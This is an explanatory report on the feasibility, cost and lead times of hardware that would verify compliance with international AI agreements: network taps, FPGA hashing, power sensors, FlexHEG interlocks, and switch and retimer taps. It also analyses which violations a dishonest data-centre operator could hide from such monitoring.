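# Hardware for Monitoring AI Chips' Power Use and Communication: Feasibility, Cost and Lead Times

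## What the monitoring devices are and what they would measure

Monitoring devices for AI chips are proposed instruments that would attach to a data centre's cables rather than be built into the chips. Some would measure how much electricity the chips draw, and others would record the data passing between chips or into and out of the building. Training a leading AI model and then running it for millions of users (*inference*) occupies thousands of specialised chips for months at a time. Computing on that scale is hard to hide, and the devices would let one party check how another uses it.

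As of early December 2026, no agreement publicly reported to be in force requires such devices. The United States and China agreed in September on a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still treats verification between the two countries as a possibility to explore.

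Research on the subject uses two terms from computer security. The *Prover* runs the data centre and must show that it follows the rules, and the *Verifier* checks the Prover's claims. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, the Prover can be a company or a state, and the Verifier can be a government body or a third party modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, plans for the hardest case, in which each side is a government acting together with all its companies. In that case, the Prover wants to run forbidden work unnoticed, and the Verifier wants to steal the Prover's models.

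Checking begins with the Prover declaring what models it trained or ran, and with what data and code. A dishonest Prover can describe its work falsely, or describe some of it truthfully and omit the rest. Outside measurement helps most against omission, because a meter registers electricity and a tap registers traffic whether or not anyone declared the work behind them. But the Verifier cannot read everything, because a full declaration contains model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), training data and customers' prompts, which no company or state would hand to a rival. The devices therefore have to provide enough evidence to expose a false or incomplete declaration while revealing very little else.

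AI chips could in principle keep such records themselves, using security features that many already have. Baker and colleagues see serious drawbacks: a flaw in a finished chip's hardware usually can't be fixed without replacing the chip, and a rival may not trust the firms that designed and made the chip. Separate devices can be added to chips already in use, and their makers can prioritize security over speed. But the Verifier then has to infer what a chip did from external measurements, with some error.

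### From the chip to the edge of the building

The fastest links in a data centre are also the shortest. They connect an AI chip to its own memory, inside a shared package, and to neighbouring chips, over copper *scale-up links* such as Nvidia's NVLink. According to Baker and colleagues, both carry terabytes per second. Attaching a monitoring device to either is difficult, because the chip and memory come as one piece and NVLink is proprietary. Measuring a single chip's power is also awkward, because it may require a redesigned server with an extra part between each chip and its power supply.

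A typical server in the worked examples holds eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). Network cards connect it to other servers and to storage, using copper cables over short distances and optical fibre over longer ones. Data rates on these connections are on the order of 100 gigabytes per second, a tenth or less of the rates at the chip, and their specifications are more open. An electricity meter can sit on the power distribution unit that feeds the server, but its reading then covers the server's other processors as well as the GPUs.

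Some newer machines extend the scale-up links across a whole rack. Cankaya's research note of April 2026, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, cites Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs by copper cable at a combined 130 terabytes per second, or about 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU. Copper is economical up to three to five metres, and data centres need fibre for longer distances. A Verifier could also put one power sensor on each rack, which would sharply reduce the number of devices but widen the margins of error.

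The level above the rack is the *scalable unit*, a block of servers with its own switches. Cankaya works with a Supermicro model of 32 servers and 256 GPUs. The unit's *storage network* connects the servers to the files they work from, so it carries datasets in and model weights in both directions. It has 128 ports of 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second each. Traffic comes in bursts, and Cankaya estimates from figures published by the Chinese company DeepSeek that average use is about 6% of capacity. *Scale-out links* join the unit to other units when many of them train one model together. They carry mainly gradients, the corrections to the model that the chips must share during training. A unit fully equipped for this has 256 such links of 400 gigabits per second each, or roughly 100 terabits per second in each direction. Both networks typically run over fibre at this level. For power,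 the Verifier can add up the readings from the unit's servers or racks.

Far less data enters and leaves the building than moves around inside it. *Edge links*, which the networking literature calls north-south, carry users' prompts, the models' answers and administrators' commands over fibre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives 100 gigabits per second as a typical capacity for one link.

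Cankaya's research note estimates the traffic, again from DeepSeek's figures. A 256-GPU unit serving a language model produces about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. Each token is sent with labels that bring its size to about 250 bytes, so the unit sends out 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, per second. A site with 200,000 GPUs would then send out about 600 gigabits per second. This figure is closer to a minimum than a forecast because Cankaya had no data on the real mix of edge traffic, so the note also allows for a hundred times as much. Even that higher figure, 60 terabits per second for the entire site, is less than the scale-out links of a single 256-GPU unit can carry. A few standard electricity meters can measure the whole building's power use.

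Some traffic does not pass through every level. A tap on the scale-out links records traffic between units but not within them, so it would miss a computation that fits into a single copper rack. The computation's instructions and results would still have to cross the edge. Not all data centres follow Nvidia's arrangement. More than 9,000 of Google's own chips, called TPUs, can communicate within a single pod, and Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one pod.

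### Taps, sensors and hashes

A *passive tap* diverts part of the light in an optical fibre to a recorder. In the simplest version, the maker fuses two fibres so that a fixed share of the light, perhaps a tenth, crosses into the second fibre while the rest continues along the first. The tap doesn't delay the traffic, but it dims the signal at the far end. The splitter is glass with no electronics, so either party can inspect it under a microscope. Copper cables need a more complex device that captures the electrical signal and digitises it.

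An *active tap* receives the traffic and sends it on, so it can even out the timing of messages and overwrite free fields in the headers (the addressing information around each packet of data), where a Prover might otherwise hide something. These steps add delay, but few users would notice it at the edge, since a language model already takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. The delay would noticeably reduce performance on scale-out links, where chips that train a model together constantly wait for one another's data. Cankaya therefore prefers active taps at the edge and passive ones inside the building.

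Both kinds need a processor for the copied data, and most designs use an FPGA, a chip whose logic circuits the user can configure after manufacture. An FPGA can keep up with very fast links and can work without software, which leaves an intruder little to attack. Its main task is to compute *hashes*, which are short, fixed-length values calculated from the data. Changing even one bit of the data produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can find other data that match the original hash, so the Prover cannot later pass off different traffic as the original. A Verifier who holds only the hash cannot read the traffic.

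Packet headers often contain random numbers that data centres do not normally keep, and without those numbers nobody could reproduce a hash that included them. So either the FPGA must separate the headers from the contents and hash only the contents, or the Prover must store the headers too.

*Analog sensors* measure physical quantities, most importantly power draw, but also temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Their readings can help show how hard and how long a chip worked, but provide only indirect evidence of what it worked on. A Verifier would use them mainly for compute accounting, which tests whether the declared work adds up to everything the cluster could have done.

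### Recording on the spot, analysis later

Recording has to keep pace with the traffic, but analysis can happen later. Cankaya's system overview illustrates this by following a single user's request. The request and its answer pass through a tap at the edge, mixed with everything else on the link. The tap hashes the packets in groups, without interpreting them. A fibre splitter then sends the same stream of hashes to the Prover and the Verifier, and the Prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else went out. The Prover keeps the original data. At this stage the Verifier knows nothing about the request, including whether one was made.

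At any later time, the Verifier can pick some of the hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The Prover feeds the data into a *trusted cluster*, a small, isolated group of computers that both sides have secured. Baker and colleagues propose that the Verifier supply and operate these computers while the Prover controls what information may leave. The cluster hashes the data again and compares the result with the recorded hashes. It then reruns the declared model on the recorded prompt to see whether it gives the same answer, checks the work for rule violations, and releases only a minimal verdict.

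If the Prover cannot produce data that match the hash, it fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the two sides have to investigate.

This assumes that the Prover can keep the original data, which is plausible at the edge but not on the scale-out links, where a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The Prover also cannot reliably delete the data and recompute them on demand, because two runs of the same computation on AI chips may differ in the last digits, and even the smallest difference produces a different hash. Cankaya's research note therefore proposes random sampling on these links, possibly with taps that store the sampled data instead of hashes.

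Sensor readings contain far less data. Baker and colleagues suggest that, once both sides have vetted the instruments, inspectors could read the sensors' logs on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do.

### What would count as feasible

Cankaya's research note sets practical requirements for taps. They must not significantly harm the network's speed or reliability. If an active tap fails on the only outside link of a unit that sells 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million, the unit loses revenue at a rate of $100,000 a day. Hardware and installation should cost less than 5% of the cost of the computing equipment being monitored, and ideally less than 1%. Manufacturers must also be able to produce the taps at scale, and data centres must be able to install them at scale.

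Cankaya prices a 256-GPU unit at about $12 million, including its share of land, power supply and cooling, and assigns two thirds of a data centre's cost to hardware. On that basis, 1% of the hardware cost is roughly $80,000 per unit and 5% is roughly $400,000.

These thresholds are one researcher's judgement of what governments and industry would tolerate. Cankaya's later system overview raises the ceiling to 10%, keeps 1% as the ideal, and adds that deployment should take weeks or months.

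When people disagree about whether monitoring hardware exists, often some mean the parts and others mean a secure product built from them that both a Prover and a hostile Verifier could accept. The parts exist for hashing traffic at the edge, since researchers have designed FPGA circuits that hash at high speed and manufacturers sell optical splitters in volume. But Cankaya knows of no commercial device that hashes traffic at full line speed without software, and the secure gateway that Cankaya and colleagues describe is a design specification that still needs engineering tests.

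Even with a finished and trusted product, it would still be uncertain whether industry could make and install enough devices. The number needed depends heavily on where in the network they are placed. The edge of a building needs comparatively few. Close to the chip, Baker and colleagues think small margins of error may require a sensor or a tap on every data centre AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

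## The case that existing parts are enough

The argument that existing parts are enough depends on placing the taps where there is little traffic to record. Cankaya's research note, to which Anjay Friedman and Mauricio Baker contributed substantially, proposes tapping the edge of the building first and then the storage network. A data centre is useful to its owner only if instructions go in and results come out. If guards and inspections ensure that a few fibres at the boundary are the building's only means of communication, all of this traffic has to cross them. In theory, a Verifier who could account for every bit on those fibres would need no other taps.

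In practice some traffic will remain unexplained, so Cankaya adds the storage network as the next layer. Its traffic includes models, datasets and *checkpoints*, the copies of a model's weights that servers save during training.

### How much traffic crosses the edge

Cankaya's estimate of 0.77 Gb/s for a 256-GPU unit starts from DeepSeek's published figures. DeepSeek used 4 servers to read prompts for every 18 that wrote answers. In a unit of 32 servers, the same ratio gives about 6 that read and 26 that write. Each writing server produces about 14,800 tokens per second:

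26 servers × 14,800 tokens/s ≈ 385,000 tokens/s

The text itself is tiny, at about four bytes per token. Nearly all the traffic is packaging, because OpenAI's streaming format, which the estimate uses, sends every token in its own message with an identifier, a time and the model's name. A message containing only the word "Hello" is 228 characters long, which Cankaya rounds up to 250 bytes:

385,000 tokens/s × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB/s ≈ 0.77 Gb/s

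Prompts arrive in one piece and need much less packaging, so they add only about 1.8 megabytes per second. An ordinary 10 Gb/s network card could handle the whole unit with 90% of its capacity to spare. A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such units:

780 units × 0.77 Gb/s ≈ 600 Gb/s

With the hundredfold allowance for other traffic, the total is 60 Tb/s, which would fill 150 links of 400 Gb/s each. Cankaya assigns one FPGA to each link, so a site with 25,000 GPU servers would need 150 FPGAs, plus about 300 transceivers (modules that turn light into electrical signals and back). Cankaya estimates that these parts would cost a negligible amount compared with the site.

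Cankaya and colleagues use rounder numbers and get almost the same result. They assume 100,000 GPUs, 2,000 tokens per second from each and 200 bytes per token, which gives 40 gigabytes per second (320 Gb/s), or 640 Gb/s for a site twice that size. The agreement is weak confirmation because both calculations rely on DeepSeek's throughput and OpenAI's message format.

The hundredfold allowance matters more than the exact starting figure. Newer chips serve more tokens per second, but a tenfold increase would still use a tenth of the allowance. A fast image generator that Cankaya ran on H100 GPUs produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model. But the packaging already inflates text about sixtyfold, and services usually compress images before sending them. For scale, Cankaya mentions a content-delivery network that connects to more than 13,000 other networks with a total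 capacity of 405 Tb/s. The allowance would give a single building about a seventh of that.

Training one model across several sites could invalidate the estimate, because the sites would have to exchange gradients over their edge links. In a reply to a reader of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya called this a tricky case because of the volume of data and the difficulty of securing the cables between sites. Cankaya expects future clusters to be large enough to make such training unnecessary. If they aren't, the Verifier would have to sample this traffic or the agreement would have to restrict it.

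Cankaya and colleagues calculate that for 100,000 GPUs, the Prover would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of data per year for later challenges, enough to fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. If the tap hashed every message separately, the hashes would take up another 200 petabytes. Both figures are deliberately pessimistic. Putting several tokens in each message, compressing the records and computing one hash per group of packets could together reduce them by orders of magnitude.

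### Hashing a 400-gigabit link

Cankaya's estimate of one FPGA per link assumes SHA-3, a standard hash function that suits hardware well. One published SHA-3 core processes about 34 Gb/s and uses about 5,500 lookup tables, the small configurable elements that make up an FPGA's logic. Twelve cores working in parallel on different groups of packets can hash about 410 Gb/s with 66,000 lookup tables. The mid-range FPGA in the estimate, a Kintex UltraScale+ KU15P, has 522,720 lookup tables, so hashing uses about 13% of them. Reading the headers takes another 5 to 10%, which keeps the total below a quarter of the chip. Other researchers have demonstrated header-reading circuits at more than 1 Tb/s.

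This estimate adds up results for separate circuits and does not measure a finished tap, but the margin is wide enough to allow for considerable error. An active tap's other job, rewriting headers, is harder because the tap has to track every open connection so that replies still arrive. Researchers at Rice University built a device of this kind, NetWarden, from a programmable switch, and Cankaya and colleagues cite it as proof that header rewriting can work at 100 Gb/s with 200,000 connections open at once. Their own Python simulation ran at 39 Mb/s, so it tested the logic but not the speed. In the system overview, Cankaya notes that nobody has yet built such a device entirely in FPGA logic, which a treaty would probably require.

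The most direct test of the hashing itself is *Network Traffic Hashing*, a 2026 lab report from Amodo Design, an engineering firm that works on AI verification. Amodo first tried the simplest approach, an off-the-shelf server with a 32-core processor and a 400 Gb/s network card. The server hashed each packet as it arrived from a second machine. Whether it kept up depended on packet size, because each packet requires some fixed work and a 400 Gb/s link can carry 595 million of the smallest packets per second. The server fell behind with packets of 64 to 512 bytes. It kept up with 1,500-byte packets using two of the three families of hash functions, and with 9,000-byte packets using all three.

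Amodo also tested Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors and encryption hardware. Its throughput levelled off at about 162 Gb/s, whatever the packet size, because all the data had to pass through the card's memory twice.

The two hash families that kept up with 1,500-byte packets in the report's tests, AES-GMAC and SipHash, use a secret key. Cankaya's design requires the Prover to recompute the hashes, so the Prover would need that key. Because neither family firmly protects against someone who knows the key, the Prover might then be able to construct different data with the same hash. BLAKE3, the only function in those tests that works without a key, needed 9,000-byte packets to reach full speed. Amodo did not run SHA-3 on the live link.

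Amodo concludes that one server per link is unlikely to be acceptable in schemes with more than 10,000 links, which probably need FPGAs or custom chips. Its own FPGA version is still to come. The number of servers is hardly a problem at the edge, where 150 would be added to 25,000. But edge traffic consists mostly of small packets, which the server could not handle, and a server runs a lot of software that an intruder could attack. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that participants in a verification workshop discussed a similar choice between programmable network cards, which make experiments easier, and FPGAs, which have better security properties.

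### Precedents in finance and classified networks

Stock exchanges have used FPGA-based capture devices for years. Deutsche Börse, which operates the Frankfurt exchange, needed to know the exact order in which trading firms' messages arrived. It installed 60 devices in its Frankfurt data centre over six months, according to Arista, which sells them. They went live in the summer of 2017, A-Team Insight reported. Passive taps copy the traffic, and the devices timestamp each packet to within about a nanosecond. Lohr and Neusüß (2019) counted more than 260 order lines and more than 500 capture ports in *Understanding an ultra-fast market through ultra-accurate time synchronization*, a talk for the exchange. Sauthoff (2024) described in *The White Rabbit Story at Deutsche Börse* how the exchange was still capturing all its network traffic this way in March 2024.

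This deployment's 60 devices are close in number to the 150 that the edge of an AI data centre would need, but the gap in speed is larger. The Frankfurt lines carry 10 Gb/s each, so 500 ports could take in at most about 5 Tb/s. That is eight times Cankaya's estimate of the text traffic from 200,000 GPUs, but only a twelfth of the total with the allowance. Cankaya lists faster products, including Napatech FPGA cards that capture two 200 Gb/s links without loss. The Frankfurt devices timestamp and store packets, whereas an AI tap would hash them and keep the contents from the Verifier.

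The comparison with exchanges is weakest on the threat the equipment would face. Cankaya's research note says that systems already operate between mutually distrustful parties, and traders do sometimes try to hide what they are doing. But the exchange owns the building, the network and the capture devices, and is allowed to read everything it records. Traders have no access to the equipment. Under an AI agreement, the devices would be in a building owned by the party under suspicion, which might be a state with a first-rate intelligence service.

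A network card for classified systems comes closer to that threat. The German company infodas makes the SDoT Secure Network Card, which is also built around an FPGA. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security approved it for information up to the German, EU and NATO SECRET levels, and its uses include military command systems, according to infodas' product page, *SDoT Secure Network Card*. A secure facility in Germany configures the FPGA after another company manufactures the chip, according to it-sa 365's trade-fair listing, *SDoT Secure Network Card*. A saboteur at the chip factory would therefore not know which circuit to attack. The FPGA contains no firmware, and the federal office checked the product in full, according to slides by infodas (2026). Airbus (2025) lists a tamper-protected circuit board and a counter for attempted attacks among the card's features.

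The card shows that a government can come to trust an FPGA network device for sensitive work, including against sabotage in the supply chain. However, it is designed to protect a computer from attacks through the network, not to record and hash the traffic of a fast link. Its SFP connectors also normally serve links well below 400 Gb/s. The approval reassures Germany and its allies, but China would have no reason to trust a card because German officials had inspected it, nor would Germany trust one because Chinese officials had.

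### Covering the storage network with hashes

Storage traffic is too large to copy. Cankaya estimates that keeping all of it in readable form would take at least as much storage as the data centre already has. A hash is 32 bytes however much data it covers, so a log with one hash per megabyte would be about 30,000 times smaller than the traffic. The taps would keep only hashes and timestamps, and the Prover would keep the files, at least until the trusted cluster had checked a sample. Cankaya considers it technically feasible for the Prover to keep training data and some checkpoints indefinitely.

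Speed is the harder requirement. Together, the 128 storage ports of a 256-GPU unit can carry 25.6 Tb/s. Hashing at that rate with Amodo's method would take 64 servers to watch 32 GPU servers. Cankaya instead relies on the links' low average use of about 6%. If several units share one bank of FPGAs, their bursts will mostly fall at different moments, and the bank can be much smaller than the combined peak. Cankaya allows for twice the average:

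12% × 25.6 Tb/s ≈ 3 Tb/s per unit

Cankaya estimates that three to six mid-range FPGAs per unit would handle this. Each would process between 0.5 and 1 Tb/s, which is more than an FPGA at the edge would, but according to the arithmetic for SHA-3, the circuits would still fit on the chip.

The scheme works only if the Prover never uses all its storage links at once. If every unit loaded a new model at the same moment, data would arrive about 22 Tb/s faster than the FPGAs could hash them. A buffer of 32 gigabytes, the size in each of the Frankfurt devices, would fill in about a hundredth of a second, after which the record would have gaps. Cankaya proposes a scheduling rule to prevent this and regards it as a minor burden, since the taps could check that the Prover obeyed it. A server can also copy a checkpoint into its own memory and send it to storage gradually over the next hundred training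 steps. For loading models, the burden depends on how often an operator needs to change many servers over quickly, and the 6% figure comes from one company's file system.

Attaching the taps is also less certain to succeed than at the edge, because it is not yet known whether the fibres carry enough light to lose some to passive taps. If the whole network uses the wrong type of fibre, the operator would first have to replace some of its transceivers.

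### Which violations would show up

Edge taps are strongest against violations that require communication with the outside world. If the Prover secretly offered a forbidden model to many users, every prompt and answer would cross the edge and leave a hash. The Verifier would need to check only a random sample of these records. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 random checks will find at least one with 95% probability, however much traffic there is. Copying a model out of the building openly would also leave hashes that the Prover could not explain.

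A more careful Prover could hide its results inside permitted answers. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a check that tolerates small differences between runs leaves some freedom in the choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this freedom at about 0.1 bits per token when the check also controls the random choices. A site with 200,000 GPUs at full load produces 400 million tokens per second, so the hidden channel would carry 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

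The remedy is to make the rerun exact. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that many systems already give identical results when the same computation runs on the same hardware and software with requests grouped the same way. With exact reruns and strict formats for other messages, Cankaya guesses that the total hidden capacity could fall to about 100 bits per second. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take about 2,500 years. But a token needs only 16 to 32 bits, so the same channel could still carry 270,000 to 540,000 tokens per day, about as much text as a few novels. The taps would then stop someone from stealing a large model or running a secret commercial service, but a secret research project could still send out a new algorithm or a list of software flaws. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their device is meant to restrict the export of results, and they leave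 hidden computation inside the building to other methods, such as compute accounting and internal taps.

Storage taps narrow the gap, because a server that loads an undeclared model or dataset over the storage network leaves a hash that matches nothing in the declaration. Cankaya notes that the taps would not detect extra, undeclared use of a declared model, since loading the model looks the same whatever the servers do with it afterwards. A Prover could also avoid the storage network by keeping files on the drives inside the GPU servers.

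How well the two kinds of tap cover training depends on how the Verifier draws the boundary. For a site that only serves models, Cankaya would treat each group of a few hundred chips as a separate island with its own edge tap. Traffic between chips that share one model stays within the island, and the islands have no untapped link they could use to train a larger model together. Existing parts are most useful in this setting because each island needs to handle only about a gigabit per second of text.

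Training across many units needs the fast links between them, so the boundary has to enclose the whole cluster. An edge tap then records the data and instructions going in and perhaps a model coming out weeks later. The storage taps add hashes of the checkpoints in between, and the trusted cluster could rerun a sample of the steps from one checkpoint to the next. A successful rerun would confirm that the declared training took place, but it would not rule out a second run on other chips in the same cluster. If the Prover started that run from a declared model, let the model generate its own training data and kept the new weights on the servers' own drives, neither set of taps would record anything that contradicted the declaration.

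## The case that full coverage needs redesigned hardware

A tap between the chips could expose a second training run of this kind, because the chips would have to exchange its gradients. But much of that exchange happens over links that are very hard to tap. Baker and colleagues conclude that tapping all communication between AI chips would require new or modified hardware next to the chip. They think taps between servers might support the rerunning of declared work but would not be a guarantee on their own, because they miss part of the traffic.

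Traffic near the chip is valuable because it includes *kernels*, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another, as well as the numbers they work on. Baker and colleagues sketch how a Verifier might use taps that log a random sample of everything that enters and leaves each chip. The Verifier would rerun some of the kernels on a trusted cluster to confirm that the chip's instructions do what the Prover claims. It would then check that the sampled kernels and data came only from the declared program, either by working out from the declared code which kernels should appear or by reconstructing the code from the kernels. Baker and colleagues call this second check an unsolved problem, so nobody yet knows how to interpret the log in full, even if the taps work perfectly.

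### A checkpoint on the chip's data path

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a device for this position called a FlexHEG. A small chip, the *guarantee processor*, observes the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules, while a *secure enclosure* protects the hardware from tampering. The processor could sign a certificate of compliance without releasing the data behind it. Some versions could also block forbidden work, which a tap cannot do.

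In a large job, each chip viewed alone may appear to be doing only ordinary matrix multiplication. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore want the guarantee processor to monitor how data move between chips. Their most robust design makes the processor an *interlock* that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the chip. The Verifier would then not need to trust the chip's internal workings.

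An interlock becomes harder to build the closer it is to the chip. Nvidia's H100 can exchange about 3 terabytes per second with memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, the standard connection to the wider network, according to Petrie and Aarne. An interlock on the memory connection would have to handle more than 20 times as much data as one on PCIe, and would slow the chip whenever it delayed a transfer. Petrie and Aarne suggest building this interlock into the AI chip, a smaller chip beside it, or the memory, all of which require help from manufacturers.

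They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add such circuits to all leading designs. The older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so replacing them would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Even if manufacturers had started when the proposal appeared in April 2025, the new chips would not have displaced the old ones before late 2028. Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027.

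They also consider retrofits, which would save time, and their most promising candidate is the network card. Operators can already replace it with another company's product, as Amazon does in its NVL72 systems. Amazon also uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers who share a machine. A FlexHEG card could monitor the traffic that leaves the server, at up to 800 gigabits per second, but not the traffic on NVLink. Large cloud companies would also have to replace custom equipment and protocols, at considerable cost.

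The card might compensate for some of this by reading the AI chip's memory directly, a function that Nvidia offers to third-party devices. This is the closest an add-on can get to seeing inside the package. However, the read requests pass through other components, which a sophisticated Prover might rig to return false contents, and Nvidia's security features can block the reads. Copying all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory at 128 gigabytes per second also takes about 0.6 seconds, during which the chip can move enough data to overwrite the memory more than 20 times, so the card would get only samples of the memory's changing contents.

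### Why copper cannot be split

Fast copper links cannot be tapped as simply as optical fibre, where a piece of glass can divide the light. At these frequencies, an extra wire joined to the cable would reflect part of the signal and distort what the receiver gets. The newest copper links carry 224 gigabits per second on each *lane*, a pair of wires. They use four voltage levels, so each pulse represents two bits and lasts about nine trillionths of a second. They also have very little signal to spare. Cankaya puts the loss at up to 45 decibels, which means that as little as one part in 30,000 of the original power reaches the far end.

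The pulses also smear into one another as they travel along the cable. The receiver needs a signal processor to undo the smearing before it can tell the four levels apart. A tap partway along would also have to undo the smearing, recover the bits, and send out a fresh signal.

A copper tap therefore has to be an active chip. Cankaya identifies two candidate locations where a chip already converts the signal into bits: the switch that connects the GPUs, and a retimer, which cleans up and resends the signal partway along a link.

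### Copying traffic inside a switch

In an NVL72 rack, the GPUs communicate through Nvidia's NVSwitch chips. Each switch chip receives a signal, recovers the bits and sends them out on another link. Cankaya proposes a modified switch chip that would copy a sample of the bits to a separate output, where the Verifier's equipment could record them. The copying would happen beside the normal path, so it would add no delay. The extra circuits would take up little space on the chip, and Cankaya compares their complexity to that of test circuits chipmakers already include.

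The switch vendor would still have to design and manufacture a new chip, and operators would have to replace the switches in existing racks. Nvidia makes the NVLink switches, and Cankaya sees no way for anyone else to modify its chips. Modifying the switch chip also works best where traffic passes through central switches. Google's TPUs connect to their neighbours in a grid, so a single modified switch chip could not cover every kind of AI hardware.

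A modified switch would also require trusting the chipmaker, which separate devices were meant to avoid. If Nvidia built the tap into its own switch, a Chinese Verifier would have to trust Nvidia to copy the traffic faithfully, and a Chinese Prover would have to trust that the new output had no hidden function.

### Adding an output to a retimer

A retimer tap would sit in the copper link. It would recover the bits, resend them as a normal retimer does, and pass a copy to the Verifier's recorder. Current retimers for this kind of signal add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, according to Cankaya, who expects the 224-gigabit generation to add more. In that time, an electrical signal travels about 12 metres along a cable, while the links in a rack are at most a few metres long. In a rack with central switches, a message between two GPUs crosses one link on each side of the switch, so retimers on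 both links would add at least 120 nanoseconds. If the rack already needed retimers, replacing them with versions that have a monitoring output would add little or no delay.

Retimers fast enough for the newest links have only just reached the market. Credo (2026), an American chip company, announced in January that samples of its 224-gigabit retimer, Blue Heron, were available and that it planned production quantities for the third quarter. The announcement does not confirm that volume deliveries took place. Credo lists support for Ethernet and for UALink and ESUN, two newer standards for scale-up links, but not for NVLink, so the chip would be of no direct use in an NVL72 rack.

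Blue Heron shows that part of the job is possible with current engineering. According to Credo's *Blue Heron* product page, the chip can recover signals after more than 40 decibels of loss. It also removes the link's error-correction code and generates a new one, so it briefly holds the data in the clean digital form that a tap needs. Its monitoring functions report the health of the link, but standard retimers do not send the data itself to an outside recorder, so the vendor would have to add an output for that.

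Covering all of the NVL72's links would take about 160 to 330 retimers with Blue Heron's capacity per rack. The links carry a combined 130 terabytes, or 1,040 terabits, per second. Blue Heron has 16 lanes in and 16 out, with a total capacity of 3.2 terabits per second, according to the trade publication Gazettabyte. The number of chips needed depends on whether that capacity counts traffic in one direction or both. All of them would need space, power and cooling in an already crowded rack.

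Using the retimer instead of the switch changes which vendor must cooperate, at least for links that follow open standards. For NVLink, a retimer that removes and rebuilds the error correction would probably also need technical information from Nvidia. Cankaya expects either method to be costly and complex, and to need a lead time of at least a year before manufacturing.

### Larger racks put more traffic out of reach

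The amount of work that fits within copper links is growing. DeepSeek spread each answer-writing copy of its model over 18 servers. If each server has eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the group has 144 GPUs and about 11.5 terabytes of memory. A GB200 NVL72 rack has 13.5 terabytes across 72 GPUs, by Cankaya's figures. A model that once needed the network between servers could therefore run inside one such rack, and the traffic between its parts would never reach a fibre where a passive tap could copy it.

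Cankaya gives about 21 terabytes for the NVL72 version of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, and about 150 terabytes for the larger NVL576, which would link several hundred GPUs. In April 2026, Cankaya described the NVL72 as the current system and the NVL576 as still to come.

Those figures also matter for training. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weight, its gradient and the running averages that guide the next correction. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs about 16 terabytes, before counting temporary results. That much data would not fit in a GB200 rack, would barely fit in the Rubin NVL72 and would leave most of the NVL576's memory free.

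Cankaya writes that an NVL576 could carry out today's frontier pretraining in a single rack, but memory alone does not establish that. Leading training runs use thousands of chips for months, so a rack with a few hundred would need far faster chips or much more time. The concern is stronger for smaller jobs, such as further training of a model the Prover has already declared, because they could finish in one rack without sending any gradients over the scale-out links.

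Fibre is also unlikely to replace copper links within racks soon. According to Credo's *Blue Heron* overview, 224-gigabit copper wiring had previously spanned only half a rack, and retimers extend it to a full one. Marvell, another chip company, demonstrated a different approach with the cable maker Luxshare-Tech in 2026. Its chips drove 224-gigabit signals through copper links designed to cross an entire rack with few components. If this approach spreads, future racks may contain fewer retimers that a vendor could adapt, and a retimer tap would add a part and a delay.

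### Encrypted traffic between chips

Even a tap in the right place may record only encrypted data. The tap could still hash that data, but to answer a later challenge the Prover would need to show what the data contained, and whether the Prover can do that depends on who holds the key.

In ordinary encryption, the server's operator usually holds the *session keys*, which protect a single period of communication. The operator, here the Prover, can store the keys and give them to the trusted cluster after the session ends. The tap remains useful, but the Prover has to keep the keys as well as the data.

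*Confidential computing* removes that option. It runs work in an isolated part of the chip, called a *trusted execution environment*, so that a cloud customer does not have to trust the owner of the machine. The chip creates the encryption keys and never reveals them to the operator. Once it deletes them, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can decrypt a recording of the traffic.

Nvidia is the main company moving in this direction, according to Cankaya. Its plans cover NVLink and, through its BlueField network processors, the storage network. Cankaya reports that Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, AMD's Instinct, and the chips made by Cerebras and Groq do not encrypt the links between chips. Encryption on Nvidia's hardware was not yet ready for large training jobs. H100-generation chips encrypt PCIe traffic in software, which slows transfers. The next generation, Blackwell,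 has faster built-in encryption, but it works end to end only if the server's main processor also supports it. Cankaya did not expect full deployment across networks before the Rubin generation.

A Verifier could ask the Prover to turn off encryption on monitored links, but this would give up some protection against a dishonest operator. Cankaya answers that edge taps would detect large-scale theft of customers' data, since the data would have to leave the building. However, the taps would not stop an operator from reading the data inside the building.

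Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the keys only to chips that the Prover oversees, if the hardware allows it. Otherwise, the Prover could leave confidential computing off during normal operation and turn it on only for occasional tests on a small share of the hardware. Cankaya also mentions an active tap that decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, but expects it to add complexity and somewhat reduce performance. Placing the compliance check inside the trusted execution environment would avoid decryption, though a rival state would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

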